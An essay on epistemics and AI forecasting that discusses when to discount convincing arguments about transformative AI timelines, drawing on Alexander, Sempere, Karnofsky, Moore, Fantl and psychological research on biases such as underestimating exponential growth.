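Few readers know their own percentages, but they can estimate them roughly as Alexander did, by reading able people who contradict each other. Someone curious about AI could read Kokotajlo and then Naam, who can't both be right about how fast AI is improving. If each seems obviously correct until the reader turns to the other, the reader has found a false view convincing.

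### Marking down a good argument

A reader who follows an argument may still have reason to discount it, for example because it has many steps. Suppose a forecast depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader can therefore find each step likely, given the earlier ones, and still think the whole argument probably fails.

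An argument with five steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has about a 33% chance of working, but its conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. If the conclusion would have a 5% chance in that case, its total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 36%. If two independent arguments of this kind lead to the same conclusion, the chance that at least one of them works is about 55%. A sceptic can also make any forecast look improbable by splitting it into more steps. Ten steps at 80% give only 11%, but if the sceptic got them by cutting each of the original five in half, he should be about 89% confident of each half, which brings the total back to 33%.

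Sempere ran into this dispute over the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. Estimates that break the claim into steps tend to come out lower, and people around him expected him to attribute this simply to bias in the method. He thought the estimates might also be low because a catastrophe requires several separate things to go wrong, and he wanted to give both explanations some weight. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive usually needs fewer steps than a forecast of catastrophe, so it deserves a smaller discount for this reason. Karnofsky's figure of one in six for a galaxy-wide civilisation already multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so a reader who lowers it again because the argument has many steps counts the same doubt twice.

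Another reason for caution is that new arguments can contain flaws nobody has found yet. Sempere gives the example of the land value tax. Many people have been persuaded that it shouldn't distort anyone's decisions, because the supply of land is fixed, but measuring what the land is worth may introduce inefficiency. He worries that forecasts about AI rest on similarly imperfect concepts. Many of the early arguments about AI's dangers were about hypothetical systems quite unlike today's, which learn from large amounts of data, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply.

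He therefore separates a model's probability from the one he finally adopts. Suppose a model gives AGI by some date a 50% chance. A reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is roughly right, and without it he would put the chance of AGI by that date at 10%. His final estimate should be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. If the model had given 1%, the same sum would come to almost 5%, so this kind of doubt counts against extreme confidence in either direction.

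### Who goes looking for arguments

Sempere's strongest objection, made in 2023, was that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments about AGI, while no community had put the same effort into counterarguments. In an exchange included in his essay, a member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared the debate to Christian apologetics. There are far more full-time apologists than full-time opponents of Christianity, so the apologists will often seem to win the argument, even to a fair-minded listener.

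Suppose ten people look for arguments for a claim and one person looks for arguments against it, and each finds two good ones. A reader will see twenty arguments for the claim and two against it. He would have seen about the same numbers if the claim were false, so he can learn very little from the count.

The forecaster also explained why the imbalance tends to last. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is one in a million will usually move on to something else. If you asked for her reasons at that point, they probably wouldn't be very good, and the advocates would have replies ready, though her reasons might be much better if she spent years on them.

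People can lose arguments to cranks even when the cranks are wrong. In *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Alexander's essay, a commenter called satt saw a good chance of losing a debate with someone who believes that the Earth is shrinking. Satt had never looked up the evidence for plate tectonics, while the other person probably had, if only to attack it. Another commenter added that unpopular views with bad arguments mostly die out before we hear of them, so the ones we do hear of tend to have arguments that sound convincing.

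But true ideas also attract advocates. Sempere, the Samotsvety forecaster, remembered large collections of ready-made replies to creationists, which were just as one-sided and were right. He also granted that the objection would have applied to correct scientific theories when they were new. When arguments are selected from one side, readers have reason to give less weight to how convincing they look, but the selection isn't evidence against the claim. Sempere still gave about a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. The imbalance has probably shrunk since then, now that people like Erdil and Naam argue at length for slower progress.

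### Letting other people judge

Someone once complained to Alexander that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and also that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thought the second complaint explained the first. Doctors have learned not to trust a plausible study until others have repeated it and somebody has analysed the combined results, and they have institutions that do this checking for them. Such deference is a sensible way to use arguments one can't judge, because somebody competent does judge them.

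It is harder to know whom to defer to about AI. Karnofsky warned against relying on AI researchers alone, because he saw signs that they hadn't thought very hard about forecasting AI, and because building a technology is different from forecasting it. We wouldn't ask only solar-energy firms, or only oil companies, to forecast carbon emissions. He thought forecasting AI was more like predicting who will win an election than like academic political science.

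A reader who deferred to AI researchers anyway would have reached a forecast close to Karnofsky's. The survey he used implied about a 20% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, though a minority who answered a slightly different question gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more cautious, using a demanding definition of AGI. Its median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with an implied chance of about 40% by 2050. A reader who defers to the panel has good reason to ignore Kokotajlo's arguments, but not to put the probability anywhere near 1%.

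### Being sure the conclusion is false

Philosophers have long argued about whether we may reject an argument just because we are sure its conclusion is false. A sceptic may argue that you can't rule out that you are dreaming, so you don't know you have hands. G. E. Moore replied that he was more certain that he knew he had hands than he was of the sceptic's premises. He could therefore reject the argument before working out which premise was wrong.

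The arithmetic supports Moore. If an argument is valid, its premises can't all be true unless its conclusion is, so the chance that they are all true can't be higher than the chance that the conclusion is. Suppose Moore gives the sceptic's conclusion a 0.1% chance of being true. Then he must be at least 99.9% sure that at least one premise is false. If there are five premises, the chances he gives each of being false must add up to at least 99.9%, so he must give at least one premise at least about a 20% chance of being false, however plausible it looks.

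William Lycan defends Moore's reply to the sceptic but lists the usual objections to it, including that it begs the question and that common sense deserves no special status. Peter Unger added that nobody has a right to hold a belief come what may. Moore's reply doesn't depend on such a right, since he only has to be more confident that he has hands than that the sceptic's premises are true.

Almost nobody can be as sure about the future of AI as Moore was that he had hands. Suppose a reader starts from Davidson's central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, and then meets an argument for AGI by that date whose premises all seem likely to him. His beliefs now conflict, so he has to change some of them. Moore would have kept his belief about his hands and doubted the premises, but this reader was only 80% sure that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2100, so he lacks Moore's reason for revising only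 the premises.

#### Kripke's paradox

In 1972 Saul Kripke described how certainty can lead to dogmatism, and Gilbert Harman published a version of the argument the next year. If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading, and I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can apparently disregard all future evidence against it.

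The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives an example. I know that my car is in the parking lot. Doug, a reliable colleague, tells me he saw a car just like mine being towed. Since my car is in the lot, I conclude that Doug's report is misleading. The same reasoning lets me dismiss a call from the towing company, and even the empty space where I left the car.

Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I knew where my car was, but after Doug's report I may no longer know it, and then I can't use that knowledge to dismiss the report. Most philosophers accepted this. Kripke saw that it doesn't stop a quick-thinking dogmatist from avoiding the evidence, for example by not answering the phone.

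Harman's answer also lets a reader ignore weak evidence one piece at a time, because no single piece is enough to destroy his knowledge. This can be a serious mistake. A piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a reader's probability only from 5% to about 7%, so he may not bother to update. Ten independent pieces of that strength would raise it to about 75%.

#### Fantl's defence of closed minds

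Most philosophers treat Kripke's conclusion as something to escape. Jeremy Fantl accepts it. In Fantl (2024), *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, he summarises the case he made in a book six years earlier. To have an open mind about an argument, in his sense, you must be willing to lose some confidence if you spend time on it, find every step compelling and can't see what is wrong. He thinks we sometimes shouldn't be willing, and he argues for this in three steps:

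1. You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though you can't find the flaw in an argument against it.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever that fact gives you decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change your mind.

If you know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy, you should disregard a clever argument that he acted under orders.

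The argument depends mostly on its first step. In a review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Gregory Stoutenburg explains Fantl's support for that step with the example of a coin. Two heads in a row are unsurprising from a fair coin, so they are weak evidence that a coin is biased. Similarly, it is unsurprising when an amateur can't find the flaw in a bad statistical argument, so an amateur's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that an argument is good.

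The earlier example shows how little a convincing argument should move the reader. If 60% of arguments for false claims convince him, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than 100/60, or 1.67, even if every argument for a true claim convinces him too. A convincing argument can therefore raise his probability from 5% to 8% at most. Such a small change supports most of Fantl's view, but Fantl thinks the reader need not change his mind at all.

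The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objected that if an expert would lose confidence after finding no flaw in an argument, an amateur should not stay confident just because he never did the work of looking for one. Fantl replied that an amateur who still knows the conclusion is false can presume that an expert would find the mistake. He conceded that the amateur may lose this knowledge if he learns that an expert has looked and found nothing.

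Ballantyne also doubted that an amateur's sense of what is obvious is worth much in a subject he has never studied. Fantl replied that it is sometimes enough, as when someone with no training in ethics sees that an act is horribly wrong. He added that amateurs can have other good support for their beliefs. Most of us, for example, know that the Earth goes round the Sun without being able to do the astronomy.

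A more practical difficulty is that people often think they know things that they don't. Biro (2022), in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, argues that people can't follow a rule about what they really know, because they can only tell what they think they know. They should therefore usually look at evidence against their beliefs. Fantl accepts that people can misapply his rule, but replies that this doesn't make it false, just as it is true that a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients may kill somebody. He admits that his book says little about how to tell when you know something.

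Fantl's argument applies only when a reader already knows that the conclusion is false, and nobody knows that about timeline forecasts. His examples include who shot Kennedy, the causes of global warming and the safety of vaccines, where a reader can point to a large body of evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that transformative AI won't arrive by 2060. A sceptic who thinks it very unlikely may be right, but he doesn't know it in the way he knows that the Earth goes round the Sun, so he can't use Fantl's argument. Forecasters can't use it against sceptics either. Both have to rely on Alexander's more modest claim that an argument which convinces a poor judge is weak evidence.

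### Where the defence stops

That claim is only about how convincing an argument seems. Biro contrasts two cases. If a magician pulls a rabbit out of a hat that looked empty, you can refuse to believe your eyes, because a good magician would make it look like that anyway. But if you are certain you are alone in a locked house and then find someone in your kitchen, you should believe your eyes.

A measurement that a sceptic can repeat is better evidence for a forecast about AI than a persuasive essay, because good writers can produce a persuasive essay whether or not the forecast is true. Forecasters can still choose which measurements to publicise, which also worried Sempere, but anyone can look for the ones they left out.

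Predictions that have come true are useful even to readers who can't follow the reasoning behind them. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an AI system will pass a certain test this year. She and a sceptic agree that a pass is 80% likely if her view of AI progress is right and 20% likely if it is wrong. If a system passes, the likelihood ratio is four, and a reader who gave her view a 5% chance should now give it about 17%, even if her arguments don't convince him.

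The reader can also ask what competent people think of the argument. If an expert finds 90% of the arguments for true claims convincing but only 15% of those for false ones, her approval is six times as likely when the claim is true, and should raise his probability for the claim from 5% to 24%. He needs to know that she examined the argument and was free to reject it. But if he dismisses the argument because he can't judge it well himself, he shouldn't also ignore the verdict of someone who can.

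Alexander also goes too far when he refuses to "admit even the slightest possibility" that an argument he can't judge might be right. He says that the right response to such an argument is to stick with his prior, but if his prior for a theory is 1%, sticking with it means admitting a 1% possibility. Davidson's priors for AGI by 2100 ran from 5% to 35%. A reader who starts from one of these and ignores every argument is left with the same prior, so he would need some other reason to say that the chance is practically zero.

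Readers who doubt forecasts of transformative AI may have got their doubts from other arguments, such as "they always say this" or "progress always runs into bottlenecks". These arguments can persuade a poor judge just as easily, so readers who distrust their own judgement should distrust it here too.

The policy also preserves whatever a person believed first. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. People there could use his defence to keep believing in astrology, and their belief would feel the same to them as his trust in archaeologists feels to him.

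Finally, the defence is for people who can't check the argument themselves. Alexander uses it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and in most other cases he trusts his own reason. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter called TimS complained that the rule only restates a person's ignorance, which he might be able to fix. Alexander thought learning enough ancient history would take him thirty years, but some questions about AI can be checked in an afternoon. For example, an accountant may have no idea whether AI will soon do the work of AI researchers, but she can give a current system last year's accounts and see what it gets wrong.

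Whether a reader should spend an afternoon examining an argument for transformative AI depends on what she would do with the answer. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a person making a decision can expect to do best by gathering more evidence, provided that this takes almost no time or money. In practice it does take time, so someone who would do nothing differently can reasonably leave the question alone. A student choosing a career, or an official planning for the next twenty years, has much more reason to look into it.

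### Should we wait for a consensus?

Karnofsky's sceptic doesn't plan to ignore the subject for ever, only until a mature field of experts agrees. Karnofsky gave three replies to this.

The first was that we may not have time. He feared that transformative AI could arrive like a slow-motion version of the COVID-19 pandemic, with far more at stake. The best analyses would point to something big, but the situation would be so unfamiliar that institutions wouldn't know how to handle it. He also asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science didn't exist yet. Waiting decades for the field to form before trying to cut emissions would be a very bad idea.

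Urgency is a good reason to act before we are sure, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is true. Suppose some preparation costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if transformative AI came early. The preparation is worth paying for if early arrival is at least 5% likely. A sceptic who thinks it 10% likely can therefore support the preparation without raising his estimate. He should also remember that people with bad arguments often say there is no time to think.

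Events since 2021 give the reply some support. A reader who decided then to wait for the experts to agree has waited five years, and nobody knows when they will.

Karnofsky's second reply was that wide attention may be the best way to find out what is wrong with the argument. He cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the quickest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had suspected for years that this might be the most important century, and they wanted to find any fatal flaw in the idea before acting on it. They first talked to AI researchers and economists, but their ideas were still too vague for anyone to refute. So they wrote technical reports, published them and paid outside experts to review them. Karnofsky believed the claim more strongly after this process.

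The review was a serious effort, and more than most people do to test their own ideas. How much it should persuade others depends on how often a false claim would survive it. If a true claim would survive 95% of the time and a false one 50% of the time, survival has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which is enough to raise a reader's probability for the claim from 10% to about 17%. A false claim as broad as these might well survive half the time, because evidence is thin and a reviewer may know only one part of the argument.

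Karnofsky hoped that the claim would get more scrutiny if it became better known, more widely accepted and more influential. Scrutiny depends more on the claim being known than on it being accepted. Critics can examine a claim that hardly anyone believes, and a widely believed claim may gain advocates faster than critics, which would make Sempere's imbalance worse. Karnofsky didn't ask people to promote the idea if it seemed wrong to them, but he wondered how any new idea could become accepted if everyone ignored ideas that lacked a consensus.

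Alexander is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments, because only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. They are also more likely to become followers of Velikovsky. A society needs some people to examine strange ideas. Most others can wait to hear the results, but someone has to pay the examiners and listen to their findings.

The third reply was that such general scepticism is dangerous. Karnofsky had earlier worked at GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar and holds its top recommendations to a very high standard of evidence. People told him that this standard could rule out some of the best opportunities, and he agreed. He thinks we should ask when our way of reasoning would fail and whether we could live with that. Someone who always waits for a consensus will almost certainly miss the early stages of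 anything enormously important, and Karnofsky would rather run some risk of deluding himself.

If readers follow a rule loose enough to accept every true warning, they will also accept many false ones. Suppose that only one in a hundred alarming claims without expert support is true. A person who acts on all of them will be wrong 99 times for every time she is right. Appealing to the size of the stakes doesn't solve this problem, because the people making the other 99 claims can say that their stakes are enormous too.

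But she can check the claims instead of acting on every alarm or waiting for a consensus. Suppose a check that takes fairly little effort passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of a thousand alarms, ten are true, and nine of those pass, along with 99 of the 990 false ones. Of the claims that pass, one in twelve is true. A second, independent check of the same quality would leave about 8 true claims and 10 false ones, each clearly worth some attention. She will miss about two of the ten true claims, whereas a person who waits for a consensus may hear about all ten too late.

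Karnofsky's third reply is meant for people who have looked into the matter as far as is practical for them and found no flaw beyond the lack of consensus and the worry about self-delusion. If an economist has gone through the growth models and found no flaw, that is some evidence that the argument is sound. A reader in the position Alexander was in with his ancient histories would probably have found no flaw in a bad argument either, so his failure to find one is almost no evidence, and he would do better to find out what the economist thought.

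## Psychological causes of dismissal and how to recognise them

Some readers may ignore a forecast of transformative AI because they have learned, as Alexander did, how easily a false argument can convince them. Others may misjudge what the forecast implies, dislike it, or take their view from their friends. Psychologists have studied habits of mind that could lead to each of these kinds of dismissal. But most of their experiments were about subjects such as epidemics, the death penalty or poker chips, and the results may not carry over to AI. People who believe in transformative AI have biases too, and some of the same experiments give reasons to doubt their judgement.

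### Underestimating exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person an hour, and the length of task it can complete doubles every seven months. After 35 months, or five doublings, that length will be 32 hours. Someone who sees the first doubling add an hour and expects another hour every seven months will predict only six hours.

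In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five more years of the same growth would give roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants guessed less than half of that. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, described these guesses with a simple model in which people apply a steady growth rate but typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. With exactly a fifth, the index would grow by 22% a year instead of 172% and reach only about 400. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people made much smaller errors when the numbers fell.

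Five numbers don't determine a sixth, however, so someone who expects pollution to level off hasn't made an arithmetic mistake. Later experiments avoided this problem by stating the growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told one group that cases of a disease were growing by 26% a day. The correct answer was about a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90% showed the bias. A second group was told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67% showed the bias. The scale of a graph matters too. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people badly underestimated an epidemic when the vertical axis was linear, but came close when it was logarithmic, with each step up the axis multiplying the number of cases.

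The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is well established, and it seems fairly easy to reduce. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three studies of Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants underestimated the past five days' growth in coronavirus cases by 45.7% on average. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them had to make four intermediate guesses first. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more.

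A forecaster can try the same exercise on a reader. She gives him the present figure and the doubling time, asks him to guess the future figure, and then has him work through the doublings. If the result surprises him and makes the forecast seem more plausible, he had probably underestimated the growth. If he calculates correctly and still expects less, he disagrees about whether the trend will last. That disagreement is reasonable, since many exponential trends eventually flatten.

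Writers on AI often suggest that people misunderstand exponential growth without checking whether they do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) assumes a doubling time of seven months and projects that AI will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. It suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, though it acknowledges that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes the same suggestion. Both infer this bias from other fields. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests in which forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. The bias would produce this error, but forecasters who understood exponential growth and expected it to slow would have made the same one.

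Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake and treat exponential growth as a law of nature. Fisher and Severini find this mistake in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written of "Moore's Law for everything", and in the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who at times seems to regard exponential growth as a built-in property of technology. Such enthusiasts need to say what could stop the growth. Working through the doublings won't help them, because they have the arithmetic right.

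### Changing one's mind too little, or too much

Some readers understand the evidence but barely change their credence. Psychologists call this conservatism (unrelated to politics). Ward Edwards summarised the early research in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968).

His best-known example uses two bags of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. You choose a bag by tossing a coin and draw 12 chips, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How confident should you be that you have the mostly red bag? A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from that bag as from the other, and each blue chip cancels out a red one. That leaves four red chips, with a combined likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so the answer is 97%. Most people say something between 70% and 80%.

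A credence of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and going from even odds to 30 to 1 takes about three triplings. People thus moved about a third as far as they should have, which fits Edwards's rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. He thought the main cause was that people understand the evidence from each chip but can't combine the evidence from several chips properly.

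They may also distrust the experimenter. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, point out that the draws in the classic experiments often weren't random, because the experimenter felt for a chip of the colour he wanted. If you suspect that half the chips have nothing to do with the bag and are equally likely to be either colour, the ratio for a red chip drops from 7/3 to 3/2, and the same 12 chips should make you only 84% confident. This moderate suspicion explains much of the gap, and it isn't a bias. A reader who doubts that an AI company reports its measurements honestly should also be moved less by them.

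More recent work casts doubt on the idea that people generally update too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that earlier experimenters had mostly used strong evidence. They gave 500 people a single card from one of two decks and varied how different the decks were. Participants underreacted to strong evidence but treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. The same pattern appeared among 500 basketball fans judging who would win a game, and in betting and financial markets. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreact when working out what is already the case but overreact when revising forecasts of future outcomes. Timeline forecasts are about the future, so readers may well overreact to AI news.

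A forecaster can check whether a reader updates too little by asking him to rate the strength of each piece of evidence separately. Suppose he starts at 5% and says that three independent results are each twice as probable if her forecast is right as if it is wrong. His odds should go from 1:19 to 8:19, or about 30%. If he says 8%, he may have failed to combine the results, or he may not really think they are independent, so she should ask. The check also works on an enthusiast who goes from 30% to 60% after one product demonstration. That update requires a likelihood ratio of 3.5, so he should be able to explain why the demonstration would have been so much less probable if transformative AI were far off.

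### Finding the unfamiliar absurd

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, described an "absurdity heuristic", by which people judge an event improbable if it doesn't resemble what they expect of the world. His examples of things that seem absurd include thinking machines and water flowing uphill. The heuristic is usually reliable, but it can make an event that is only unfamiliar feel as impossible as one that breaks the laws of physics. As an example, he cited people who refuse heavily subsidised flood insurance because they have never seen a flood.

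The essay is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Psychologists have studied a related error in emergencies, often called normalcy bias, in which people keep expecting things to be normal after a disaster has begun. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When students sat with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters and ignored the smoke, only one student in ten reported it. Several who didn't report the smoke said afterwards that they had thought it was steam or something else harmless.

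The smoke experiment is mainly about taking cues from others. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed that people are less likely to step in when others are present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that no event would make it socially safe for everyone to take AGI seriously at once. That is an inference, and the comparison assumes that AI has given a similar warning sign. The students could all see the smoke, but sceptics and forecasters disagree about whether AI's progress is a sign of anything comparable.

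If a reader dismisses a forecast because it sounds absurd, his credence is likely to depend on the wording. A forecaster can ask him how likely it is that by 2060 software will do essentially all the work of a research laboratory, and later ask the same about "transformative AI", explaining that she means the same thing. If his first answer is 30% and his second is 3%, he is reacting to the name. She can also ask what he would have said in 2015 about a program that writes other programs from a plain English description. If he would have called that absurd too, he has a reason to trust the feeling less. The feeling still deserves some weight, because it may reflect a sensible prior that he hasn't put into words.

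### Judging evidence by its conclusion

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment with 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Students on each side thought the study they agreed with was better conducted, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. After reading both studies, each side reported that its views had grown stronger.

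The finding that people judged the studies unevenly has held up better than the finding that their views grew further apart. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large experiments in 2020, one of them on the death penalty, and found little sign that unwelcome evidence backfires. People on both sides tended to move toward whatever evidence they read. This should reassure a forecaster who worries that arguing with a sceptic will harden the sceptic's view.

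Judging a study by its result is sometimes reasonable. If someone announced a perpetual motion machine, you would be right to look for the trick. Lord and his colleagues accepted this, but thought the students went wrong by marking down a study because it contradicted their belief and then treating its apparent weakness as further support for that belief.

Biased assimilation can happen even when people don't want a particular answer. Ziva Kunda studied motivated reasoning, in which they do want one. In an experiment she published in 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, whom the claim didn't threaten. In an influential 1990 review, Kunda added that people can't believe whatever they like. They look for reasons that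 might satisfy a neutral observer, and adopt the conclusion they want only if they find some.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have criticised much of the later research, especially on politics, for failing to separate what people want from what they already believed. Someone who rejects unwelcome evidence may also have had good reason to expect it to be wrong. Similarly, a translator may reject an AI forecast because it threatens her living, or because she corrects machine translations every day and knows how bad some of them are.

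In a 1984 follow-up to the death penalty experiment, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people whether they would have judged a study's method the same way if the same study had produced the opposite result. This largely removed the bias, while asking them to be fair did little. When someone dismisses METR's measurements because the tasks are unrealistic, a forecaster can check for this bias by asking whether that person would have made the same objection if METR had found that progress was slowing. Forecasters should ask themselves the same question about measurements they dislike.

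### Loyalty to a group

Beliefs can also show which group a person belongs to. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that this often makes it sensible for a person to believe what his friends believe. An ordinary voter who is wrong about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but one who disagrees with everybody he knows may lose their respect.

Kahan and his colleagues tested 1,111 American adults. Some saw a table of invented results for a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More users than non-users improved, but a smaller share of them did (75%, compared with 84%). People who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same kind of table presented as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. On this version, people who were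 good with numbers did much better when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

A famous result suggested that intelligence makes political bias worse, but it hasn't replicated well. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Forecasters therefore have little reason to think that clever sceptics are especially prone to using their intelligence to defend their group.

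Psychologists had also long disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both sides are equally rigid, or extremists are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together supporters of all three views. They went through 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and the only one everyone accepted was how far a person's beliefs move towards new evidence.

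Their two studies had 6,181 American participants. People rated the accuracy of a political statement, such as that the economy does better under Democratic presidents, from 0 to 100. They then read a short report of research supporting the statement and rated its accuracy again. Depending on the topic and the study, 54–68% of people moved towards the evidence and 11–25% moved away from it. In the first study, liberals moved by about 20 points on average and conservatives by about 18. Shifts were about one point smaller for each standard deviation increase in conservatism, and 1.0 to 1.5 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in extremism. The team called these effects very small.

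The evidence came from apparently neutral sources, mostly universities, and participants gave their second rating immediately, so some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Bowes and colleagues also didn't check whether the changes lasted. Still, anyone who assumed that the extreme conservatives or extreme liberals in these studies couldn't be persuaded would have been badly wrong.

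With AI, the groups that matter may be professional rather than political. A researcher in one field may not want to sound like people in another, or like a start-up founder. The sign of this is that a reader talks mainly about who believes the forecast. That isn't conclusive, because a reader who defers to others also cares who believes it. It helps to ask whether he would reconsider if people he respects came to agree with the forecast. If he would, he is deferring to them. If he says they would then have joined the wrong crowd, he probably objects to the crowd.

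### Too many false alarms

People who have heard many false alarms may stop responding to new ones. In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornado casualties with each area's record of false warnings. They found that expected deaths were 12–29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. They didn't observe why people died, so this is only indirect evidence that people had stopped responding to warnings.

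In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a program that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made them follow it more often and make better decisions. A forecaster who says "40% by 2050" may therefore cause less warning fatigue than one who announces that AGI is coming, though the experiment did not test forecasts about AI or warnings that take decades to check.

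People reasonably trust a source less after it has raised false alarms, but fatigue makes them ignore new sources too. To recognise fatigue, the forecaster should ask which forecast failed and who made it. A fatigued reader may have no particular forecast in mind, or may hold a promise from the 1960s against someone who wasn't born then. They may even count forecasts that aren't due yet, such as Karnofsky's 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060.

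### What makes people believe too easily

A detailed story can make an unlikely event seem likelier. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters and analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations that year. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and break together. Other researchers have found similar results many times, although people make the error less often when they see both versions or think in frequencies.

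Forecasters use detailed stories too. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, follows the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. Such details can expose gaps in a forecast, but each one makes the whole story less probable while making it easier to picture. Readers who find the scenario convincing can check whether the details have misled them by writing down the probability of superintelligence by a given date, and then the probability of the whole story. If the second number isn't much lower than the first, they have been misled.

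People also overrate their own importance. In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives separately how much of each household job they did, and the two shares usually added up to more than the whole, partly because people remembered their own contributions more easily. MacAskill suspected something similar in people who think they live at the most important time in history. For an AI researcher, that belief is also flattering, since it makes an ordinary job part of the biggest event in history. She could ask herself whether she would find the same evidence as persuasive if it showed that biologists were about to transform the world and AI mattered little.

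Her colleagues are unlikely to ask her that if they all believe the same thing. In a study published in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of people in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other political questions. After the discussion, each side's private views were generally more extreme, and views within each group were more alike.

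Opinion in a group can also be lopsided before anyone speaks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, lists several early polls on when AI would reach human level. One had 21 respondents, all at a 2009 conference on AGI, and another had 35 from a 2011 conference on machine intelligence. People who thought AGI was impossible had little reason to attend the AGI conference.

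*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) may have found this effect in a more recent survey. It asked experts how likely computer systems with subjective experience were to exist by 2040, and what they thought the other experts in their group would say. On average, those who worked on AI research and policy guessed that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. Perhaps many respondents thought they knew something their peers didn't. Or perhaps the survey attracted people who expected early dates, and respondents didn't allow for this when guessing.

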